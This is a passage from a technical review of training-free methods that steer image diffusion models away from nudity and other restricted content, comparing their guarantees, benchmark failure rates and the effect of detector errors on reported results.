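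A finite set of examples also changes which region the method excludes. Suppose the value $-2$ is unsafe too, but the examples contain only 3. With a width of 1, a prediction at $-2$ gets a weight of $e^{-12.5}\eta$, about four millionths of the maximum. The method can thus push samples away from unsafe images that resemble the examples, but it has little effect on new kinds of unsafe images.

The problem is even clearer in text. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) applies the same theorem to models that fill in masked words. Masking hides words but never changes them, so a partly masked text with even one visible word that differs from an unsafe example cannot have come from that example, and the exact formula gives the example no weight. With a finite list of examples, the exact formula would therefore prevent little more than verbatim copies.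 Yusuf and colleagues instead use a relaxed formula that can respond to similar texts, and they acknowledge that it biases their estimate of the weight. In their tests, the benefit of adding examples levelled off at about 500 to 1,000.

That paper's abstract describes the method as steering text towards "provably safe regions". A follow-up, *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), states that the implementation "offers no theoretical safety guarantees on generated data" because the weight is approximated. The follow-up restricts the correction to words that the network's internal activations mark as risky. It proves that the correction is exact if its strength equals the odds that the text is unsafe, but nobody can calculate those odds.

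### Image tests of the safe denoiser

Kim and colleagues tested the safe denoiser on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 515 example images, which the same model had generated and a nudity detector had flagged. The prompts came from three collections that other researchers had designed to provoke nudity. An image counted as a failure if the detector gave it a nudity score above 0.6. On the largest collection, with 1,000 prompts, the unprotected model failed in 96.2% of cases. The safe denoiser alone reduced this to 63.3%, SAFREE, which removes unsafe meaning from the prompt, reduced it to 60.1%, and the two together reduced it to 46.9%. The safe denoiser added about 0.02 seconds to a run of about four seconds.

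With Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, the failure rate on 79 prompts fell from 30.4% to 20.3%, a difference of eight images. A test on a wider range of harmful content used 3,000 example images and a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be inappropriate. The average estimate fell from 0.223 to 0.187 without other protection and from 0.153 to 0.144 on top of SAFREE. In the second comparison, the estimates for illegal activity and shocking content rose slightly.

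Two further tests used the method on its own. With a model of labelled photographs, the researchers asked for chihuahuas while excluding images of chihuahuas. The share of outputs that a classifier recognised as chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero. With a model of faces, they excluded female faces, whose share fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. An exact safe denoiser would have reduced it to zero, so most of the remaining share must come from the approximations. Yusuf and colleagues recommend retraining instead when the unsafe part is comparable in size to the safe part, as it is in the face test.

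### When should the sampler push?

Two of the same researchers returned to the question of timing in *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026). Their method pushes the predicted clean image away from unsafe examples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ along the gradient

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,Z(x)\Big(x - \sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \frac1N\sum_i e^{-|x-y_i|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and favour the nearest examples. The push thus points away from a local average of the examples and fades with distance. The safe denoiser, as implemented, pushes in the same direction.

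Kim and colleagues also present Shielded Diffusion, the method of Kirchhof and colleagues that moves predictions out of balls around protected images, as a special case. But they match the sizes of the two pushes at only one distance, and the pushes differ greatly close to an example. With a single example and a fixed width $\sigma$, the push in Safety-Guided Flow is strongest at a distance of $\sigma$ and falls to about a sixth of its maximum at $0.1\sigma$. It therefore does little to stop a sample that is about to copy the example almost exactly, whereas Shielded Diffusion pushes such a sample hardest.

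The theorem on timing uses a barrier function $b$, which is non-negative on the allowed set. Near the boundary, it assumes that a push of strength 1 raises $b$ at a rate of at least $\mu$ and that the unguided sampler changes $b$ at a rate of at most $L|b|$. With $\lambda(u)$ as the strength of the push at time $u$ and a constant $L$, the theorem states that the sample has reached a safety margin of $\delta$ by time $s$ if

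$$e^{Ls}\,b(x_0) + \mu\int_0^s e^{L(s-u)}\,\lambda(u)\,du \;\ge\; \delta.$$

The factor $e^{L(s-u)}$ is largest for small $u$, so the same total push gets more weight if it comes earlier. This is reasonable while the sample is outside the allowed set, because the unguided sampler may carry it farther away and an early push prevents the error from growing.

The inequality in the proof has the wrong sign inside the allowed set, and the theorem as stated is false. In one counterexample, $b(x) = x$, the sample starts at $\delta/2$, there is no guidance, and the unguided sampler halves $x$ by time $s = 1$. Then $L = \ln 2$, so the left-hand side is $2 \times \delta/2 = \delta$ and the condition holds. Under the theorem, the final margin should be at least $\delta$, but the sample ends at $\delta/4$. When the unguided sampler pulls a safe sample back towards the boundary, a late push away from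 the boundary increases the final margin more than an early one.

The argument for switching guidance off after time $s$ also assumes that the unguided sampler never leaves the allowed set from then on, which is most of what a guarantee would have to prove. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the push may not point in the direction in which $b$ increases.

The case for early guidance therefore rests on experiments. Kim and colleagues used the three collections of nudity prompts to test what happened when the push was active during different parts of the run. Failures were rarest when it acted in the first 20% or 40% of the run. They were more common when the push started later. They were also more common when it started at the beginning but lasted longer, even when the total amount was held constant. The push in these tests was 20 times as strong as in the main comparison,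 except where they lowered it to keep the total constant over a longer period, so part of the harm from late guidance may come from its strength.

The sampler settles a picture's coarse layout first, so early guidance suits content that depends on that layout. Preventing near copies of one particular picture might need late guidance, since the exact steering term for a small excluded ball stays close to zero until little noise is left. The researchers tested this kind of exclusion on a model that had memorised its training images. The 95th percentile of the outputs' similarity to the training set fell from 0.437 to 0.317 with guidance throughout the run, and to 0.328 with guidance that stopped early. Stopping early reduced protection only slightly, and image quality was much better than with guidance throughout. The 95th percentile does not show how similar the closest copies were to the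 training images.

### Balls around protected images

Shielded Diffusion excludes the union of balls of radius $r$ around the reference images. Because this set is explicitly defined, the method allows a stronger guarantee than is possible when an open-ended kind of content is known only from examples. If the balls do not overlap, the corrected prediction lies outside all of them. If the last step also adds no noise and outputs that prediction, the final image lies outside them too, however large the errors in the score. Kirchhof and colleagues also claim the guarantee for the generated images, but they derive it only for the corrected prediction.

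In their largest test, they protected all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and generated 50,000 new ones. Comparing every prediction with every protected image would have been slow, so they used an approximate search, which can miss some of the nearest images.

| Sampler | Outputs inside a ball | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 7.60% | 2.4 seconds |
| Quickest search | 1.08% | 4.6 seconds |
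| Most thorough search | 0.16% | 13.5 seconds |

Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, about 80 images in the last row, to the search. With 7.6% of outputs forbidden, generating images and discarding the forbidden ones would take only 1.08 attempts on average, though they reject this method as wasteful. It would take about 2.6 seconds per image, plus one search for each finished image. If that search is exact, no forbidden image gets through. Steering makes more sense in the paper's other application, where each new image must differ from all those already generated for the same prompt and an unguided model may keep producing similar ones.

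How well the guarantee protects a picture also depends on how distance is measured. Kirchhof and colleagues measure it between compressed codes, where pictures with similar colours and composition are close together. A mirrored or recoloured copy of a protected picture could therefore lie outside the ball and still be recognisable. They suggest a distance based on meaning instead, but have not tested one.

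### Using examples to find the place to change

A newer method uses examples mainly to locate the problem within a picture. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), the operator divides a broad concept into narrower families. Each family contains unsafe phrases such as "naked body", example images, and safe replacements such as "clothed person". The sampler then makes three decisions:

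- **When to act.** It compares the direction in which the prompt changes the network's noise prediction with the direction in which the unsafe concept changes it. Once the two are similar enough, the correction stays on for the rest of the run.
- **Where to act.** The network's attention maps show which parts of the picture match each family's phrases or example images. Each location goes to the family that fits it best.
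- **What to change.** In those places, the sampler adds the direction of the safe phrase and subtracts that of the unsafe one.

The images affect only the second decision, and the push comes from text. Kil and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful content with 60 prompts each. A vision-language model graded the pictures, and those with no violation or only a partial one counted as successes. The success rate averaged 73.6%, compared with 35.0% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 57.6% for the best competing method. Removing the example images lowered it to 65.0%, so they helped but were not essential. Results ranged from 98.3% for sexual content to 46.7% for illegal activity.

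The paper doesn't prove anything about where outputs end up. The excluded region has no exact boundary, because the phrases and pictures don't determine, for example, which images count as harassment. A theorem could at most cover how the grader classifies images, and the sampler doesn't use the grader.

Kil and colleagues also retested the safe denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow, each combined with SAFREE. The table compares the original papers' failure rates, which are based on the nudity detector, with the share of pictures that the vision-language model graded as full violations.

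| Method | 79 prompts, original | 79 prompts, retest | 1,000 prompts, original | 1,000 prompts, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE alone | 27.8% | 11.4% | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| With the safe denoiser | 12.7% | 12.7% | 46.9% | 23.7% |
| With Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 7.6% | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | – | 2.5% | – | 15.4% |

In the retest, the safe denoiser no longer improved on SAFREE, and the advantage of Safety-Guided Flow was much smaller. Kil and colleagues were comparing competitors with their own method. They changed both the sampler and the grader, so the retest does not show which change removed the benefit. On the smaller collection, the results for SAFREE alone and SAFREE with the safe denoiser differ by one picture. Even the best method in the retest produced full violations for about 150 of the 1,000 prompts.

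## How well does steering keep restricted content out of image generators?

Nobody has a formula for content such as nudity or violence, so the evidence on steering image generators away from it comes from tests. On 1,000 prompts that provoke nudity, the best recent methods reduced restricted images from well over half of outputs to about one in six. Such figures depend heavily on the detector. For one safeguard tested on the same prompts, published rates of restricted images range from 12.5% to 51.4%.

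### How the tests work

Researchers run the generator, with and without steering, on prompts that are likely to produce restricted images. A detector labels the finished images, and the share labeled restricted is the remaining rate. Most of the tests below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model from 2022, with 50 sampling steps. The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, an open-source network that detects exposed body parts. It returns a probability, and the researchers choose the threshold above which an image counts as restricted.

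To measure side effects, researchers also generate images from harmless captions, usually from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. FID depends on the number of images. One method below scores 20.95 on 10,000 images and 17.14 on the full set of 30,000, so FIDs from different papers are not comparable. The CLIP score measures how well each image fits its caption. Because FID and CLIP scores are computed on harmless prompts, they do not show whether steering ruins the images for other prompts.

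### Steering away from a description

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion in 2023, and later papers still use it as a point of comparison. The operator describes the unwanted content in words. At each step, the network predicts the noise with this description $u$ and without any text, and the sampler subtracts a multiple of the difference from its usual guided prediction:

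$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}}(x) - a\,\big[\epsilon(x,u) - \epsilon(x)\big].$$

A noise prediction is the score times a negative number, so this pushes the sample away from $u$ with strength $a$. The method sets $a$ separately for each number in the compressed code. It is zero where the sample is not moving towards the unwanted content and at most 1 elsewhere.

The correct strength, like the safe denoiser's exact weight, would be the odds of a restricted output. Those odds have no upper limit, so a cap of 1 makes the push too weak when a restricted output is most likely. However, Safe Latent Diffusion also has a momentum term, which carries over corrections from earlier steps and can strengthen the push.

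*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested Safe Latent Diffusion, using NudeNet to detect restricted images. The method reduced the share of restricted images from 79.7% to 48.1% on a set of 79 prompts, from 80.9% to 62.9% on a set of 116, and from 96.2% to 88.1% on a set of 1,000. FID on harmless captions worsened from 25.0 to 36.5.

Kil and colleagues tested the steering method's four standard settings, from weak to maximum, using a vision-language model to grade the images. On the 1,000 prompts, the model graded 63.8% of unsteered images as full violations. The weak setting raised this to 73.0%, and the maximum setting lowered it to 46.1%. NudeNet also flagged more images with the weak setting than without steering, so the increase is not specific to one detector.

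The maximum setting also left many images with no content relevant to the category being tested. Across seven kinds of harmful content, it reduced full violations from 63% to 22% on average, but the share of images with no relevant content, such as pictures with no person in them, rose from 2% to 38%. The share that stayed relevant without being a full violation rose only slightly, from 35.0% to 39.5%. For self-harm, 87% of the images were no longer relevant. A detector that only checks for violations would count nearly all of these as successes.

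### Changing the prompt's meaning during the run

Safe Text Embedding Guidance leaves the image alone and steers the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use an ordinary detector for finished images. At most steps, the sampler does the following:

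1. It predicts the clean image from the current noisy state and the embedding $c$.
2. It computes a safety score $g$ for this prediction. For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence in each exposed body part it finds.
3. If the score is too low, it moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score, $c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g$, and continues with the new embedding.

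The factor $\rho$ sets the strength. For violence, a CLIP score for words such as "bleeding" takes the place of NudeNet.

According to the abstract, the method "aligns the underlying model distribution with safety constraints". The supporting theorem expands the score to first order in $\rho$ and shows that shifting the embedding is similar to adding a steering term. The theorem does not limit the share of restricted outputs. The steering term would be exact only if the probability of a safe output had a form that comes from the method's own update rule, not from the images. The theorem's term also includes the derivative of the shift with respect to the noisy image, which the sampler omits because it holds the new embedding fixed when it evaluates the score.

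In a comparison of running times, the nudity detector NudeNet flagged 92% of unsteered images. With Safe Text Embedding Guidance, it flagged 8% to 21%, depending on the settings, compared with 24% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 64% for the prompt filter SAFREE. Safe Text Embedding Guidance also kept images closer to the unsteered originals. On 3,000 harmless captions, FID improved slightly, from 23.2 to 22.0, but the CLIP score worsened from 32.0 to 31.1.

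Using NudeNet for both steering and scoring could make the method look better than it is, as the steering classifier did in Dhariwal and Nichol's early experiment, so Na and colleagues repeated the nudity evaluation with a different detector. The two detectors gave different results in some cases, but the method still outperformed competitors whose images stayed about as close to the originals.

In another test, the image generator was prompted for 20 pictures in the style of Van Gogh while the safeguard was suppressing that style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then had to attribute each picture to one of five painters. It chose Van Gogh for all the unsteered pictures, for 60% of those made with Safe Latent Diffusion, and for 30% of those made with Safe Text Embedding Guidance. Random guessing would give 20%.

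### Deciding at each step whether to correct

Decoupled Safety Control adds a further correction to an existing safeguard. At each step, it uses predictions the safeguard has already computed to find one direction associated with the unwanted content and another associated with the harmless part of the prompt. It then computes two candidate corrections, a direct one and one that removes part of the push against the harmless content. It discards any candidate that overlaps too much with the harmless direction or affects too little of the picture, and adds the remaining one that best matches the unwanted direction, or nothing if both were discarded.

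Over the last 28% of the run, the added correction fades by up to 85%, whereas in the exact theory the push on a sample still outside the allowed set grows. *Decoupled Safety Control* contains no theorem, so the evidence for the method comes from its tests. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the test images with a stochastic sampler, and the table shows the share to which NudeNet gave a nudity probability above 0.6.

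| Safeguard | 79 prompts | 116 prompts | 1,000 prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| With Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| With Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| With Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |
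| With Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

On the 1,000 prompts, the advantage over Safety-Guided Flow is too large to be due to chance. With SAFREE as the base, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 22 to 29 percentage points. On the 79 prompts, however, the rates of 2.5% and 5.1% correspond to only two and four images. Two failures in 79 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

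Replacing any one of the method's five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate on the 1,000 prompts from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%, so the gain depends on combining all five.

In a wider test on seven kinds of harmful content, the added correction showed a smaller benefit when people judged the images than when a classifier did. The classifier's average estimated probability that an image was inappropriate fell from 15.3% with SAFREE alone to 8.8% with the correction, a reduction of 42%. The share of images that people labelled inappropriate fell from 13.0% to 10.7%, a reduction of 18%.

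### Many safeguards on the same prompts

Kil and colleagues compared 12 safeguards, including their own, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a deterministic sampler. For some of them, the table gives the share of full violations as judged by the vision-language model. FID here measures how far a safeguard's images for harmless captions are from the unsteered generator's.

| Safeguard | 142 prompts | 151 prompts | 1,000 prompts | FID |
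|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 74.2% | 63.8% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 6.3% | 25.8% | 46.1% | 18.5 |
| SAFREE | 4.9% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 9.0 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 2.8% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 7.8 |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 1.4% | 2.6% | 15.4% | 6.3 |
| SDD (retrained model) | 4.2% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 4.7 |
| RECE (edited model) | 1.4% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 10.3 |

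SDD and RECE, which change the generator's weights instead of steering it, also leave violations, so steering is not clearly worse than the main alternative. RECE's 1.3% on the 151 prompts, which looks like the best result in that column, may be misleading because 28.5% of its images there contained no person.

An operator usually has to exclude several kinds of content at once. When the sampler had to avoid all seven kinds together instead of separately, SAFREE's average success rate fell from 54.5% to 41.9%, while the rate for Kil and colleagues' method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, hardly changed (73.6% and 73.1%). Part of the latter's lead comes from settings tuned for each kind of content. When it used the same settings for all seven kinds but still handled each separately, its rate was 66.0%, slightly above the 64.8% of TRCE, a method that retrains the generator.

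The ranking changed when NudeNet relabelled the same images. On the 1,000 prompts, it flagged 42.5% of the images from Example-Based Spatial Guidance and 12.5% of those from SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow. Such detectors can mistake ruined images for safe ones, as Kil and colleagues argue. But that does not explain this gap, because by their own model's grades, only 3.8% of the images from Safety-Guided Flow lacked a person.

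The violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. Under its instructions, the vision-language model classifies a topless person wearing trousers as a partial violation, which counts as a success for the safeguard. For an operator who wants to exclude partial violations too, the rate for Example-Based Spatial Guidance on the 1,000 prompts rises from 15.4% to 32.7%. The next table lists the different rates for one safeguard, SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, on this collection.

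| Who or what labelled the images | Source | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, threshold 0.8 | Kil and colleagues | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model, full violations | Kil and colleagues | 18.6% |
| NudeNet, threshold 0.6 | *Decoupled Safety Control* | 42.3% |
| Vision-language model, partial or full violations | Kil and colleagues | 44.6% |
| Five doctoral students | *Decoupled Safety Control* | 47.9% |
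| ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier | *Decoupled Safety Control* | 51.4% |

The two papers used different samplers, which may explain some of the spread. But Kil and colleagues' three figures all come from the same images.

### How detector errors change the rate

Let $r$ be the true share of restricted images, $s$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of allowed images that it wrongly flags. The apparent rate is

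$$s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Kil and colleagues checked their vision-language model against people's labels for 328 images. The model caught 32 of the 34 full violations, so $s$ is 94%. It also labelled 53 of the other 294 images as full violations, so $f$ is 18%. A safeguard that prevented every violation would therefore still have an apparent violation rate of 18%. If a safeguard reduced the true rate from 60% to 5%, the apparent rate would fall from 64% to 22%, about a threefold reduction instead of a twelvefold one.

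Misses, by contrast, make the reported rates too low. If steering cut the true rate of restricted images from 60% to 5%, a detector that caught two thirds of them and never raised a false alarm would give rates of 40% before and 3.3% after. The relative improvement would be correct, but the true remaining rate would be 1.5 times the reported one.

The comparison is misleading if steering also changes the detector's accuracy. Suppose the detector catches 90% of restricted images from the unsteered generator but only 50% of those from the steered one, perhaps because the steered ones are less explicit. A true drop from 60% to 20% in the share of restricted images would then be measured as a drop from 54% to 10%.

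Something similar happened on the 1,000 prompts. With Safe Latent Diffusion as the base, people labelled 44.1% of the images from Safety-Guided Flow as unsafe, while NudeNet flagged only 29.7%, so NudeNet must have missed at least 32% of the unsafe images. For Decoupled Safety Control, people labelled 15.3% as unsafe and NudeNet flagged 16.9%, so some of NudeNet's flags were false alarms. These errors reduced Decoupled Safety Control's lead from 29 percentage points by human labels to 13 by NudeNet's. With another pair of methods, such errors could make the worse one look better.

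One cannot simply correct a published rate with error rates from another set of images. Solving the formula for $r$ with the vision-language model's error rates gives a negative number for any apparent rate below 18%, which includes most of the rates for the best safeguards. The 328 images covered eight kinds of content, and the model's agreement with people ranged from 93% for sexual content to 70% for harassment. Its false alarms must be much rarer for nudity than they are on average.

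### Stronger steering and fewer steps

An operator could turn up the steering strength until violations fell to a tolerable rate, provided that stronger steering always reduced them. Some tests have measured how far it does. Na and colleagues used 250 prompts that provoke violent images and varied the threshold that triggers a correction. Lower thresholds trigger corrections more often. The table shows the share of images that GPT-4o judged potentially offensive or distressing.

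| Generator | No steering | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 89% | 72% | 47% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 88% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| SDXL | 96% | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| LCM (four steps) | 98% | 77% | 48% | 20% |

More frequent steering reduced restricted content for every generator, but at least a fifth of the images remained restricted even at the lowest threshold. The images also differed more from the originals. For FLUX, the similarity score fell from 0.85 to 0.60, where 1 means no change. FID on harmless captions rose by only one or two points, because few harmless images trigger a correction.

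Kil and colleagues tried much larger changes in strength on 60 sexual prompts. Their own method had a success rate of at least 96.7% at strengths from 10 to 100, but only 73.3% at 500. When they removed the cap in Safe Latent Diffusion, its best success rates were 80% to 88%, about the same as with the cap at the stronger standard settings. At a strength of 500, between a third and 85% of its images no longer contained a person. Increasing the strength alone therefore does not bring the method closer to exact steering, because the steering direction is still only an estimate.

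Steering for longer can increase violations. When Kil and colleagues applied Example-Based Spatial Guidance at every step, rather than only after signs of the unwanted content appeared, full violations across the seven kinds of content rose from 12.1% to 18.3%.

The same method's average success rate fell as the steps became fewer and longer, from about 74% with 50 steps to 60% with 10 and 52% with 5. Failures include both full violations and images that lost the relevant content, so these figures don't show how much of the decline comes from violations.

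### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a safeguard is tested on 1,000 prompts, with one image generated for each, and fails on 2% of them. One image per prompt is too few to tell whether every prompt has a 2% chance of failing or 20 prompts fail every time and the rest never do. In the second case, a user who finds one of the 20 prompts gets a restricted image on every attempt. Even in the first, a user who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

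An average violation rate of $v$ over $n$ prompts means that the rate on any one of them is at most $nv$, which is useless here because $nv$ exceeds 100%. The average sets no limit on the rate for other prompts. Rates are higher on prompts chosen to defeat safeguards. SAFREE's rate of full violations was 3.3% on 60 sexual prompts from a general collection of harmful requests, but 20.2% on the 1,000 prompts chosen to defeat safeguards.

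To test repeated attempts, Kil and colleagues ran their sampler 24 times on each of 79 prompts, with varying amounts of extra noise, and graded the image that NudeNet rated most explicit for each prompt. Only one of the 79 selected images was a full violation. This tests reliability better than generating one image per prompt, although it would overlook a violation that NudeNet had missed.

### Is a large reduction enough?

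Supporters of these methods present them as partial protection. *Decoupled Safety Control* describes its method as "a practical layer of safety control", and Kil and colleagues recommend combining steering with a prompt filter and a review of finished images. In such a system, a large reduction in restricted images is valuable even without a guarantee. By NudeNet's count, the unsteered generator would need 26 attempts on average to produce one acceptable image for the 1,000 prompts. With SAFREE and Decoupled Safety Control, it would need 1.2, so rejecting the remaining failures would take little extra computation.

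The layers also make up for each other's errors. People judged 13.1% of that combination's images to be unsafe. If a final check caught two thirds of them, 4.4% of attempts would end with the release of an unsafe image. This assumes that the check works as well on steered images as on unsteered ones, which the NudeNet figures give reason to doubt.

The extra time and memory that steering needs depend on the method and the software. Decoupled Safety Control adds 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image. But Kil and colleagues found that SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion themselves more than tripled the running time, while Na and colleagues found an increase of less than 50%. Safe Text Embedding Guidance raised graphics memory use from 8 gigabytes to 45, or to 23 with less precise arithmetic.

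These rates can be criticized because researchers report them with more confidence than they support. Kil and colleagues argue part of this, saying that a detector alone cannot distinguish a safe picture from a ruined one, though they are promoting a competing method. Their own headline figure has a similar weakness, because it counts partial nudity as a success. Na and colleagues write of "effectively removing unsafe content", but at their strongest setting between 20% and 32% of the images in the violence table were still restricted. In all three papers, the researchers test their own method against others, mostly on fixed collections of prompts.

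A developer could remove much of the uncertainty about a detector by asking people to label a random sample of the images it passed. If they found nothing restricted among 300 images, the $3/n$ rule would put the rate of restricted images among all passed images for those prompts at no more than about 1%.
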